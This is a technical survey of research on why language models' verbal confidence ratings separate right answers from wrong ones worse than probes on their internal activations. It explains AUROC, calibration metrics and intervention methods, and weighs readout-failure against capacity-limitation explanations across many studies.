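# Why language models' stated confidence diverges from their internal correctness signals: readout failure or capacity limitation

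## What is compared when stated confidence is set against internal signals?

When a user asks a large language model how likely its answer is to be correct, the model gives a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers call this output *verbal confidence*. It is the easiest measure of the model's uncertainty to obtain, because it requires no access to the model's internals, but it is often a poor one. Small classifiers that use the model's internal activations frequently separate right answers from wrong ones better than verbal confidence does, and researchers disagree about why.

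If a model answers one trivia question correctly and another incorrectly but states 95% confidence in both, its ratings don't distinguish the two answers. Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with about four billion parameters, usually behaves this way. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) gave it 1,000 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. It answered 57% correctly, but 97.7% of its confidence ratings were at the top of the scale. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer receives a higher score than a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Cacioli also trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input, on 2,000 other questions. On the original 1,000 questions, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on which part of the network the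 activations came from.

One explanation is *readout failure*, in which the model contains usable information about its correctness but the process that generates the rating does not transmit it. Miao and Ungar (2026) defend this view in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. The other is *capacity limitation*, in which the model does not represent its own correctness in a form it could report, and the probe picks up something else. Podolak and Verma (2025) come close to this view in *Read Your Own Mind*, where they conclude from experiments on a reasoning model that it has no hidden confidence available to it until it has written out some alternative answers.

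### How a model produces an answer and a rating

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, works on *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector of a few thousand numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings information into a position from earlier positions but never from later ones, and then a small feed-forward network, or MLP, processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, and this running sum is the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and writes to it, so it is the natural place to look for information about correctness and to alter it.

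After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

The model generates its confidence rating the same way it generates its answer, by predicting the next token. The main prompt used on Gemma 3 27B in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) contains the question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and finally the word "Confidence" with a colon. The model then predicts what follows the colon. Nothing in the architecture ties that prediction to the probabilities of the answer's tokens or to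 whether the answer is true, so any such link has to come from training.

The *post-answer position* is the line break directly after the answer. The activations there cannot depend on the rating instructions, which come later in the text, because the model can attend only to earlier text at each position. The model therefore computed any information they contain about the answer's quality without seeing a request for a rating.

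Studies differ in whether they ask for confidence before or after the model answers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, also let the model answer first and then asked for a number from 0 to 99. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked both before and after the answer, and one of Miao and Ungar's prompts tells the model to rate its chances without solving the problem. The literature calls both kinds of rating "verbal confidence", although a rating given before the answer is a forecast about a question and one given afterwards is an assessment of a particular answer.

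### The confidence signals

Verbal confidence can be a number, a category or a yes-or-no verdict. For categories, Kumaran and colleagues give the model ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a probability range. They score the reply as the midpoint of its range, so "Highly likely" counts as 0.85. In the yes-or-no form, or *self-judgement*, researchers ask the model whether the answer is correct, and the probability it assigns to "yes" can serve as a graded score.

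Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether these formats agree, using five models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They asked the models for a confidence number, for one of five confidence labels, and for a decision to answer or pass. A correct answer scored one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a pass scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score only if the chance of being right exceeded two thirds. The rank correlation was 0.13 between numbers and labels and −0.07 between numbers and decisions. Even when the stated number was 90 or higher, the models passed 27% of the time.

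Some prompts that ask for confidence make models' answers much less accurate. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) found that five of seven models scored below 5% accuracy with a ten-category prompt, although the same models had answered most questions correctly with a numeric prompt. Any measured gap between stated confidence and internal signals therefore depends on the probe and the prompt used, and a better prompt might narrow it.

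*Log-probability confidence* does not require asking. It uses the probabilities the model assigned to its answer tokens t₁ … tₙ, usually as an average of their logarithms, so that long answers do not score lower merely for being long:

mean log-probability = (1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

An answer's sequence probability is how likely the model was to produce those exact words. A true answer with several equally good phrasings can score low because the probability is split among them.

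*Entropy* looks at the whole distribution over possible next tokens v instead of the chosen one:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Token entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Cacioli computed it at the first token for Gemma 3 4B and found that low entropy predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.701, well above that of the model's confidence ratings.

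*Self-consistency* is the degree to which repeated samples give the same answer. *Semantic entropy* refines this measure by grouping samples that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups. In Podolak and Verma's example, a model asked where the mathematician Charles Babbage was born answers Cambridge five times and London twice, which gives an entropy of 0.86 bits. Babbage was most likely born in London, so the example also shows that the majority answer can be wrong.

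Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for self-consistency in Gemma 3 4B, but this should not be taken at face value, because the self-consistency score there is the number of correct answers in ten samples, which requires the answer key. Self-consistency usually measures only how many samples agree, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would get a perfect score.

### Probes

A linear probe computes

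p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector at one layer and token, w holds one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps the sum w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far h lies along it. p is the estimated probability that the answer is correct.

To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on a large set of questions, stores h for each one and grades the answers, with y = 1 for correct and y = 0 for incorrect. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise

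−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

usually with a penalty on large weights. The language model itself stays frozen. With thousands of weights and perhaps only a thousand examples, a probe can simply memorise its training set, so the score that counts is the one on held-out questions. Kale trained on 60% of the 1,800 examples in each subject area and tested on the rest. Kumaran and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation: they split the data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and rotated. Even this can leak if near-copies of a question land on both sides of the split. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, therefore ran a second check that held out whole families of related arithmetic problems.

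Picking the best-scoring layer can also inflate a probe's result. The 0.837 for Gemma 3 4B is the best of six combinations of layer and token. The combination that Cacioli treats as primary scored 0.805, which is the fairer figure and still far above 0.554.

A larger imbalance, which no split of the data removes, is that the probe is trained on hundreds or thousands of graded answers, while the model gets one line of instructions. When a probe outperforms the model's stated confidence, this shows that a trained probe can extract the information from the activations, but not that the rest of the network can.

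What a probe detects also depends on the labels used to train it. Goel and colleagues planted errors in earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained probes to detect them. The probes scored above 0.98 at detecting the errors but were close to chance at predicting whether those errors would make the final answer wrong. A probe that detects errors in the text therefore does not necessarily predict incorrect answers, although both abilities are easy to describe as the model knowing about its mistakes.

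### Changing activations to see what they do

Probes only establish correlations. To find out what an activation causes, researchers change it in the middle of the computation and watch the rating.

*Steering* adds a chosen vector v to the residual stream, h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations for 25 answers with the highest confidence ratings, then subtracted the average for 25 answers with the lowest to get v. All 50 answers were correct, so v reflects a difference in ratings, not correctness. If ratings rise when α is positive and fall when it is negative, the direction influences the rating, but this doesn't show whether it normally carries information about the answer's correctness.

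*Activation patching* runs the model on an intact input and then on a corrupted version, for instance one with the answer's tokens replaced by meaningless averages. During the corrupted run, the researcher copies in the intact run's activation at one layer and token position. If this restores the original confidence rating, the activation there holds enough information to produce it. A variant, the swap, copies the activation from a different question with a higher or lower rating.

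*Ablation* instead removes information from the network. The usual form, mean ablation, replaces an activation with its average over many questions, which removes whatever was specific to the current question while keeping the values in a normal range. If the rating changes, the model was using the activation. An unchanged rating is weaker evidence that it wasn't, since the same information may reach the output by another route. Researchers can also block a route directly by setting the attention from one position to another to zero. Results from all of these methods are best compared with the same intervention at a neighbouring token, because almost any sufficiently rough change to a network will alter its output.

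### Discrimination and calibration

Once each answer i has a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1 and an outcome yᵢ (1 if correct, 0 if not), there are two separate things to measure. *Discrimination* is how well the signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and AUROC measures it:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

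AUROC depends only on how a signal orders the answers, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. The two answers in each pair normally come from different questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can then score well simply by recognising which questions are hard, which doesn't work when both answers are to the same question.

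*Calibration* is agreement between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into bins b of similar confidence, each holding n_b answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in b − mean confidence in b|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

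Lower is better for both. The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together. It equals reliability (calibration error) minus *resolution* (how much accuracy differs between the bins) plus a term fixed by the overall accuracy.

Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them correct, and rates them all at 95%. All 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are ties, so AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. The ten answers fall into one bin with accuracy 0.60 and confidence 0.95, so ECE is 0.35. If the model rates all ten at 60% instead, ECE drops to 0, which is perfect calibration, but AUROC is still 0.5. The table adds two other ways of rating the same ten answers, with bins ten percentage points wide.

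| Ratings | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all ten | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 60% for all ten | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four correct), 40% for five (two correct) | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 99% for the six correct, 97% for the four incorrect | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The last row has the worst ECE and Brier score, yet its ratings identify every error. Relabelling 99% as "right" and 97% as "wrong" would produce a perfect signal, but relabelling would not help the first two rows, because their ratings never differ. The third row resembles what real confidence signals achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the average AUROC in the literature at about 0.71 and simulates a calibrated signal of that quality. In the simulation, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also requires withholding 52%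 of the correct ones.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that any constant rating equal to overall accuracy, like the 60% forecaster's, has zero calibration error. Ghosh and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They compared three signals, after recalibration, on 842 questions of which the models answered 28% correctly. Verbal confidence had the best ECE, at 0.037, against 0.050 for a probe trained to predict disagreement between samples and 0.070 for agreement between samples. But it also had the worst Brier score, 0.171 against 0.152 and 0.147, and half the resolution of sample agreement, so ECE ranked the three signals in reverse order of usefulness. Most of the verbal confidence values stayed near the base rate, though they still carried some information, since a constant 28% would have had a Brier score of about 0.20.

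This affects how to read any claim to have repaired a model's confidence, because better calibration need not mean that any information about individual answers reached the output. Zhao and colleagues applied mean ablation to ten components of Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, while it was rating its answers to factual questions, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.570 to 0.018. But the ablation writes the same fixed values into those components for every question, so at those points it can only remove information about individual answers. Ratings that barely varied and happened to fall near the model's accuracy would produce the same drop. More information about individual answers has reached the output only if the ratings become better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

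## How large is the gap between what probes detect and what models say?

The gap varies a lot between studies. When models give their confidence as a number, classifiers trained on internal activations score anywhere from nearly 0.4 AUROC higher than the models' own ratings to about 0.14 lower. Classifiers are more consistently ahead on calibration, often by a wide margin, but relabelling the ratings can often close a calibration gap.

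### Early work

Early results on self-evaluation were fairly encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. It measured P(True), the probability that a model assigns to "True" when asked whether an answer it has proposed is correct. With worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was well calibrated, and most measures of its performance improved with model size. The examples improved calibration more than discrimination. Most of these models were next-token predictors that had not been fine-tuned into assistants, so the results don't carry over directly to the chat models in later studies.

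Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, trained a classifier on hidden activations instead of asking the model. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), the classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, trained on activations from two models of about seven billion parameters and tested on topics left out of the training data. The activations came from ready-made true and false statements, not from answers the models had produced. Orgad and colleagues (2025) studied cases where a model generates a wrong answer although its activations encode the right one. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that they also found that the signal is concentrated in the tokens of the exact answer and generalises poorly from one dataset to another.

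Cacioli summarises two studies of the confidence that models put into words. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence from models trained on human feedback can be better calibrated than token probabilities, though it is still too high with simple prompts. Xiong and colleagues (2024) compared many ways of asking models for their confidence and found miscalibration with all of them.

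*InternalInspector I2* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested both approaches on the same questions, using Llama 2 7B and six datasets. On TriviaQA, self-evaluation had an ECE of 0.465, compared with 0.163 for Azaria and Mitchell's type of classifier and 0.073 for a larger network trained on the activations of all layers. The choice of classifier therefore matters a lot, since the larger network had less than half the calibration error of the simpler one. When confidence above 50% was counted as a verdict of "correct", self-evaluation gave the right verdict less than 38% of the time on every dataset. A model that rated all its answers as correct would score its own accuracy on this measure, so the low figures probably mean that Llama 2 7B rated many wrong answers as correct.

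### Ratings that hardly vary

Small open-weight models tend to give almost every answer the same high confidence rating. Cacioli prompted seven instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters to answer each of 524 TriviaQA questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and the lowest share for any model was 72.4%. AUROC ranged from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B.

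All seven models also failed a validity screen that Cacioli adapted from clinical personality tests. But the screen counts every rating of 50 or more as "high", so a model that gave 60 to all its wrong answers and 95 to all its right ones would also fail. The raw distribution of ratings is better evidence that these models used very little of the scale.

Cacioli trained no probes in this study, so it measures only the models' stated confidence. The paper still concludes that the models carry information that their ratings lose, citing a correlation of 0.50 between a question's difficulty and its average confidence across the seven models. Because that average is computed from stated ratings, the correlation shows that a weak signal reaches the ratings and becomes visible when they are pooled. It is not evidence that the models hold information missing from their ratings.

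In the Gemma 3 4B experiment, all six of Cacioli's probes beat the ratings' AUROC of 0.554, but their scores varied widely by layer. At the last token of the answer, the probe scored 0.619 in the first layer, 0.837 in the middle layer and 0.805 in the last. On 498 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, the ratings did no better than on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.535. Cacioli used these measurements as the baseline for an attempt to close the gap by fine-tuning, and Kale has a similar aim.

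First-token entropy, which doesn't require a probe, has an AUROC of 0.701 for Gemma. That is 0.147 above the ratings, more than half of the 0.251 gap between the ratings and the last-layer probe. The first-layer probe also beat the ratings, with a score of 0.619. The network has done little processing after one layer, so that score probably reflects simple features of the text, such as which words the answer contains.

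The low AUROC of the ratings follows largely from their lack of spread. Of 1,000 answers, 428 were wrong, and about 977 ratings were at the top of the scale. Suppose those 977 ratings had all been the same number and all 23 lower ratings had gone to wrong answers, which is the best possible case. The remaining 405 wrong answers would then tie with every correct one, and the result would be

AUROC = (23 + ½ × 405) / 428 ≈ 0.527

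The actual figure is slightly higher, so differences within the top band, such as between 95 and 100, must be somewhat informative. Still, a model that uses so little of the scale cannot separate right answers from wrong ones well, whatever information it has internally.

### Overconfident ratings that rank answers well

A model's stated probabilities can be much too high and still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3 8B trained to predict news events. They compared its stated probabilities with a probe on 3,020 forecasts, ten for each of 302 questions. The probe had about half the calibration error (ECE of 0.044 against 0.093), but AUROC was nearly identical (0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated probabilities). The stated probabilities were about right below 50% and too high above it. Forecasts that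 the model put at 93% were correct 70% of the time, and those it put at 75% were correct 44% of the time.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the model's stated probabilities ranked the forecasts on this test as well as the probe did. The two differed in scale, but the model was not holding back as much as the title suggests. The prompt may have helped, since it explained the Brier score with a worked example and told the model to maximise its score, whereas Gemma 3 4B was simply asked for a percentage.

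The probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on other news sources, but by a smaller margin. On questions from Sky Sports, ECE was 0.064 for the probe and 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions from Al Jazeera, it was 0.140 and 0.178, so both were poorly calibrated. Stated confidence also lost most of its ability to rank the Al Jazeera forecasts, with an AUROC of 0.587.

Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison with two general-purpose models from Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air. The probes' AUROC was about 0.1 higher than that of stated confidence, and the ECE of stated confidence was above 0.25 in both models. Some of the AUROC gap may come from leakage, because the probe's input included the model's written reasoning, which sometimes contained its answer or a probability. In cases without such leaks, the gap was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air. For GLM-4.7-Flash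 it was 0.055, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.111, so there may be no difference in ranking for that model.

Factual questions can produce far larger calibration gaps. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on TriviaQA and applied it without retraining to three other question sets. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people, places and things, Qwen3 14B answered 27% correctly. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529, compared with 0.014 for the probe. Despite this poor calibration, the stated ratings separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. Their AUROC was 0.812, higher than the forecaster's, though still below the probe's 0.913.

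To find out where the probe's lead comes from, Xi and colleagues also compared only right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.650, no better than counting how often the model gave each answer. The probe mostly identifies which questions the model can answer, and is much worse at identifying the right answer among several to the same question.

### Small, absent and reversed gaps

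In some comparisons, the model's ratings outperform the probe. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked six models for a score from 0 to 100, using one prompt that didn't let them answer first and another that came after they had answered. They then trained random forests, classifiers made up of many decision trees, on the activations at the first token of the answer. On TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B's ratings after answering had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.647 for the best layer's classifier. Gemma 2 9B's ratings without an answer had an AUROC of 0.742, compared with 0.616 for the classifier. For the other four models, the classifier's AUROC was 0.04 to 0.11 higher than that of the ratings from the better prompt. On MMLU, the classifier did better for all six models.

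A weak classifier probably explains the reversals. Liu and colleagues also tried features from the *logit lens*, a method that converts the activations at each layer into probabilities for the next token. With these features, the classifier scored 0.790 for Llama 3 8B and 0.747 for Gemma 2 9B. Neither score differs significantly from the better prompt's, so these two models show no clear gap in either direction on trivia questions. The same features also produced the largest gap in the study, for Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, where the classifier scored 0.939 and the model's ratings scored 0.562. Liu and colleagues conclude that asking a model for its confidence is of little use. Their MMLU results support this, but their trivia results for Llama 3 8B do not.

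The gap can be very large on one type of question and absent on another. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models answers to judge and measured confidence with P(True) instead of a numerical rating. On TruthfulQA, a dataset of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen2 7B's P(True) had an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while a simple classifier on its activations scored 0.93. On three ordinary datasets, P(True) scored 0.93 to 0.95 and the classifier 0.91 to 0.97. Cho and colleagues argue that the model confidently asserts the misconception, so anything computed from its output probabilities reflects that belief and not whether it is true. An earlier version of the abstract states without qualification that the correctness signal "exists internally but is not expressed in outputs". The later version restricts the classifier's advantage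 to misconceptions, which fits the results much better.

Probes can also perform about as well as other output-based signals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe at the last token before the answer had an AUROC of 0.59, and calibrated confidence from token probabilities had 0.62. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.198 for a linear probe, against 0.222 for the best of four output-based signals. After all the signals were recalibrated, the probe was only slightly ahead.

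Whether a probe or the model's stated confidence does better can depend on whether the measure is AUROC or ECE. Sarfati and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3 8B to state calibrated confidence in its answers to maths problems, then tested it on 580 answers to competition problems unlike the probe's training data. The probe ranked the answers best, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the next best method, token probability. But the model's stated confidence, after recalibration, had a lower ECE than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

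The table shows the main comparisons for stated confidence. In each pair, the first figure is for the model's ratings and the second is for the probe. A dash marks an unreported figure. For Liu and colleagues, the ratings come from whichever prompt did better, and the probe figures are for raw activations.

| Model and questions | Answers tested | Source | Discrimination: AUROC, stated / probe | Calibration: ECE, stated / probe |
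|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven 3–9B models, TriviaQA | 524 per model | Cacioli | 0.527 to 0.683 / – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 1,000 | Cacioli | 0.554 / 0.805 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | about 1,300 | Liu and colleagues | 0.783 / 0.647 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | about 1,300 | Liu and colleagues | 0.742 / 0.616 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 1,531 | Liu and colleagues | 0.590 / 0.740 | – |
| Qwen3 14B, EntityQuestions | up to 10,000 | Xi and colleagues | 0.812 / 0.913 | 0.529 / 0.014 |
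| Qwen3 14B, NQ-open | up to 10,000 | Xi and colleagues | 0.705 / 0.826 | 0.436 / 0.078 |
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, news forecasts | 3,020 | Sarfati and colleagues | 0.758 / 0.756 | 0.093 / 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, news forecasts | 2,960 | Sarfati and colleagues | 0.669 / 0.768 | 0.287 / 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, news forecasts | 2,960 | Sarfati and colleagues | 0.691 / 0.783 | 0.255 / 0.102 |
| Qwen2.5 models, recall and maths | 842 | Ghosh and colleagues | resolution: 0.032 / 0.052 | 0.037 / 0.050 |

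The rows are not strictly comparable. On NQ-open, a dataset of real search queries, Qwen3 14B gave no usable rating for 28% of its answers. Xi and colleagues score each signal on the answers it covers, so the two figures in that row are based on somewhat different sets of answers. Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated all their signals first, and their probe predicts whether repeated samples will disagree, not whether an answer is correct.

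### What the prompt does

Liu and colleagues tested two prompts on the same models and questions, and the results show how much the wording and order of a request can matter. Llama 3 8B's AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.591 when it rated its chances without answering to 0.783 when it answered first, while Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.742 to 0.592. Using only the worse prompt for each model would put its AUROC 0.15 to 0.20 below the logit-lens classifier's, but the better prompt nearly closes that gap.

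A comparison across studies supports the same conclusion. Qwen2.5 3B had an AUROC of 0.527 on TriviaQA in Cacioli's screen and 0.687 in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Cacioli asked for the answer and the rating in one reply, while Liu and colleagues asked for the rating in a separate step. The studies also used different questions and graders, and Cacioli ran compressed versions of the models, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference of 0.16 is larger than most of the gaps in the table.

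Ghosh and colleagues compared formats more systematically, using three groups of factual-recall questions and three of maths problems. They decided in advance that different ways of asking should correlate at 0.60 or more if they measure the same thing. The closest pair, confidence labels and the decision to answer or pass, reached only 0.25. The low correlations are probably due in part to saturation, since 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or higher, which left little variation to correlate with other formats. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that larger models' ratings are more consistent across prompts, so the problem may be worst in the small models that most probing studies use.

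### What recalibration and pooling do

In Ghosh and colleagues' study, the models' stated ratings have a low ECE because they stay near the base rate. In nine of ten combinations of model and question group, the recalibrated ratings never exceeded 50%. The ratings' lead over the probe in ECE also depends on the number of bins. With 10 bins instead of 15, it almost disappears, at 0.033 against 0.034. The probe's lead in resolution is much larger in relative terms.

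Pooling easy and hard tasks can also make stated confidence and the probe's signal look more alike than they are. Their raw correlation was 0.086, but it rose to 0.83 after Ghosh and colleagues recalibrated both separately for each combination of model and question group. They attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between groups. Recalibration pulls both signals towards each group's accuracy, so they agree about which groups are hard while still disagreeing about individual questions.

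### What the choice of layer does

Reporting the best score from many layers favours the probe, since researchers usually ask for confidence in only one or two ways. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes at 36 layers and seven points in the forecaster's reasoning, with three methods of combining activations across tokens, and scored all 756 probes on the test questions. Even with this advantage, the probe they selected only tied with stated confidence on AUROC, which makes the tie more convincing. For the GLM models, they chose the layer on separate validation questions. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which examines models that generate text by diffusion, reports the best layer's score without confirming it on a separate set of problems.

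The statistical inflation from this practice may be small. Cho and colleagues compared their usual scores with those from a stricter procedure that chooses the layer without seeing the test questions. The difference was 0.005 for Qwen2 7B, and they found no inflation for GPT-2 Large. Real differences between layers matter more. In Gemma 3 4B, moving from the first layer to the middle one raised the probe's AUROC by 0.218, nearly as much as the gap between the ratings and the last-layer probe. Xi and colleagues found that their probes worked best across a broad region about 60 to 65% of the way through the network, so results there don't depend on choosing one particular layer.

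A probe's score should also be compared with a baseline other than the model's ratings. Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier whose only input was the words of the question. Its AUROC for predicting disagreement between samples on factual-recall questions was 0.67 to 0.89, depending on the model and question group. The probes beat it by 0.04 to 0.13 at their best layer, but at the earliest layer where they worked, they failed to beat it in nine of eleven cases. Much of what these probes predict can therefore be predicted from the question's wording alone.

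## What do the two explanations predict?

The distinction between readout failure and capacity limitation depends on what counts as information that a model can use. A confidence rating can fail to reflect an answer's correctness in four ways.

Information about correctness may be *absent*, meaning that nothing in the activations indicates whether a particular answer is right. This can happen, for example, when a model has learned a false date in the same way as it learned the true ones. A probe can still beat chance by detecting something that tends to accompany errors, such as an obscure topic.

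The information may be *unusable*. The activations differ between right and wrong answers, but in a pattern that the later layers cannot turn into a rating. A large classifier trained outside the model might still detect the pattern.

The correctness signal may be *unrouted*, meaning that the later layers could use it but did not learn during training to carry it to the position where the model outputs a confidence number.

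The information may instead be *distorted*. In that case, it reaches the components that produce the rating, but something there shifts or overwhelms it, such as a strong general bias toward "95".

There is little dispute that absent information is a capacity limitation and distorted information is a readout failure. Two intermediate cases are harder to classify. In the first, a probe finds a pattern that the later layers cannot use. A researcher who takes a successful probe as proof of knowledge will call this a readout failure, even though the model has nothing it could report. In the second, the information is unrouted, and the classification depends on what "could report" means, because the model cannot report the information with its present weights but perhaps could after a little training.

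The difference between unusable and unrouted information is also a matter of degree, which depends on how much a later component's weights would have to change to pick the information up. Attention heads and MLPs take their input from the residual stream through weight matrices, so a later component could pick up any linear direction if its weights were different.

### What the authors mean by the terms

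Miao and Ungar call overconfidence "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit" because they find that the accuracy signal and stated confidence lie along separate directions, which is the unrouted case. Cacioli also rejects capacity limitation but uses "readout failure" to cover distortion too, since the evidence cited for it includes Zhao and colleagues' work on components that inflate ratings. In the study of seven small models, Cacioli again describes a "readout problem", but notes that the test does not show what these models could express with a more elaborate prompt.

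Goel and colleagues suggest that the layers producing the output never use the error signal their probes detect, which would make the signal unrouted. However, it tracks errors planted in the text and barely predicts whether the final answer is wrong. Podolak and Verma conclude that internal confidence is absent in a reasoning model until the model has written out alternatives.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* fits neither explanation well. It treats stated confidence and token probabilities as two lossy readouts of one internal confidence state. The activations explained variation in each measure that the other measure missed, so the readouts do lose some information. But the activations predicted correctness only modestly, so most of the lost information may have little to do with whether the answer is right.

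### Finding the stage where information is lost

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, show how to separate some of these cases by measuring at several stages. They gave models the premises of a logic problem and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Of the 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half had one edit that made them invalid. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe, tested on proof structures left out of its training, had an AUROC of 0.964.

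Most of the information about validity survived until the model picked a token, although from these two numbers alone it seems that almost none did. Villuri and colleagues measured the margin, the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". Without any probe, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But every margin was positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the model would switch to "no". Replacing that threshold with one fitted on other proof structures raised accuracy to 81.0%. This is therefore mainly a case of distortion, and only the remaining AUROC difference of 0.076 between the probe and the margin is a candidate for the two disputed cases.

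Villuri and colleagues applied the same method to a second task, in which an ant moved around a grid and the model had to judge a claim about where it ended up. On paths of four to six moves, the probe scored 0.581 and the margin 0.538, and they conclude that there was no verdict to recover. But they define absence in terms of linear probes, so a verdict in some nonlinear form would count as absent even if later layers, which are nonlinear, could use it.

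These are verdicts on conclusions the researchers supplied, so the figures don't apply to a model rating its own answers, though the method does. For a rating from 0 to 100, the equivalent check would be to look at the probabilities of all the number tokens instead of only the number the model picks. If a model that always outputs 95 gives slightly more probability to 60 when it is wrong than when it is right, information about correctness reached the logits.

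### Why a gap alone decides nothing

Let C be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Let A be all the activations from which the model computes its confidence statement, and S the statement itself. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(C; A) = H(C) − H(C | A)

Here H(C) is the entropy of correctness, and H(C | A) is the entropy that remains for someone who has the activations. Given A, the statement depends only on the random draw that selects each token, which has no connection with correctness, so I(C; S | A) = 0. Expanding I(C; A, S) in both possible orders then gives

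I(C; A) = I(C; S) + I(C; A | S) ≥ I(C; S)

By the data-processing inequality, no function of a representation can contain more information about a property than the representation does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) applies this to probing in general. A model's stated confidence therefore can't contain more information about correctness than its activations do, and it contains less unless it preserves all of that information. A gap in the activations' favour is normal under either explanation.

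The probability of being correct given the activations is a single number that contains everything the activations reveal about correctness, and rounding it to a whole percentage loses very little information. Because the rating scale itself forces so little loss, a large gap needs an explanation beyond the inequality.

It also holds only if the activations are the ones that feed the statement, a condition that experiments often break. A probe usually gets one vector, from one layer and one token, while the rating can draw on every earlier position through attention. Llama 3 8B's ratings could beat the classifier in *LLM Microscope* without violating any theorem because the classifier had only the first token of the answer, while the model rated the whole answer.

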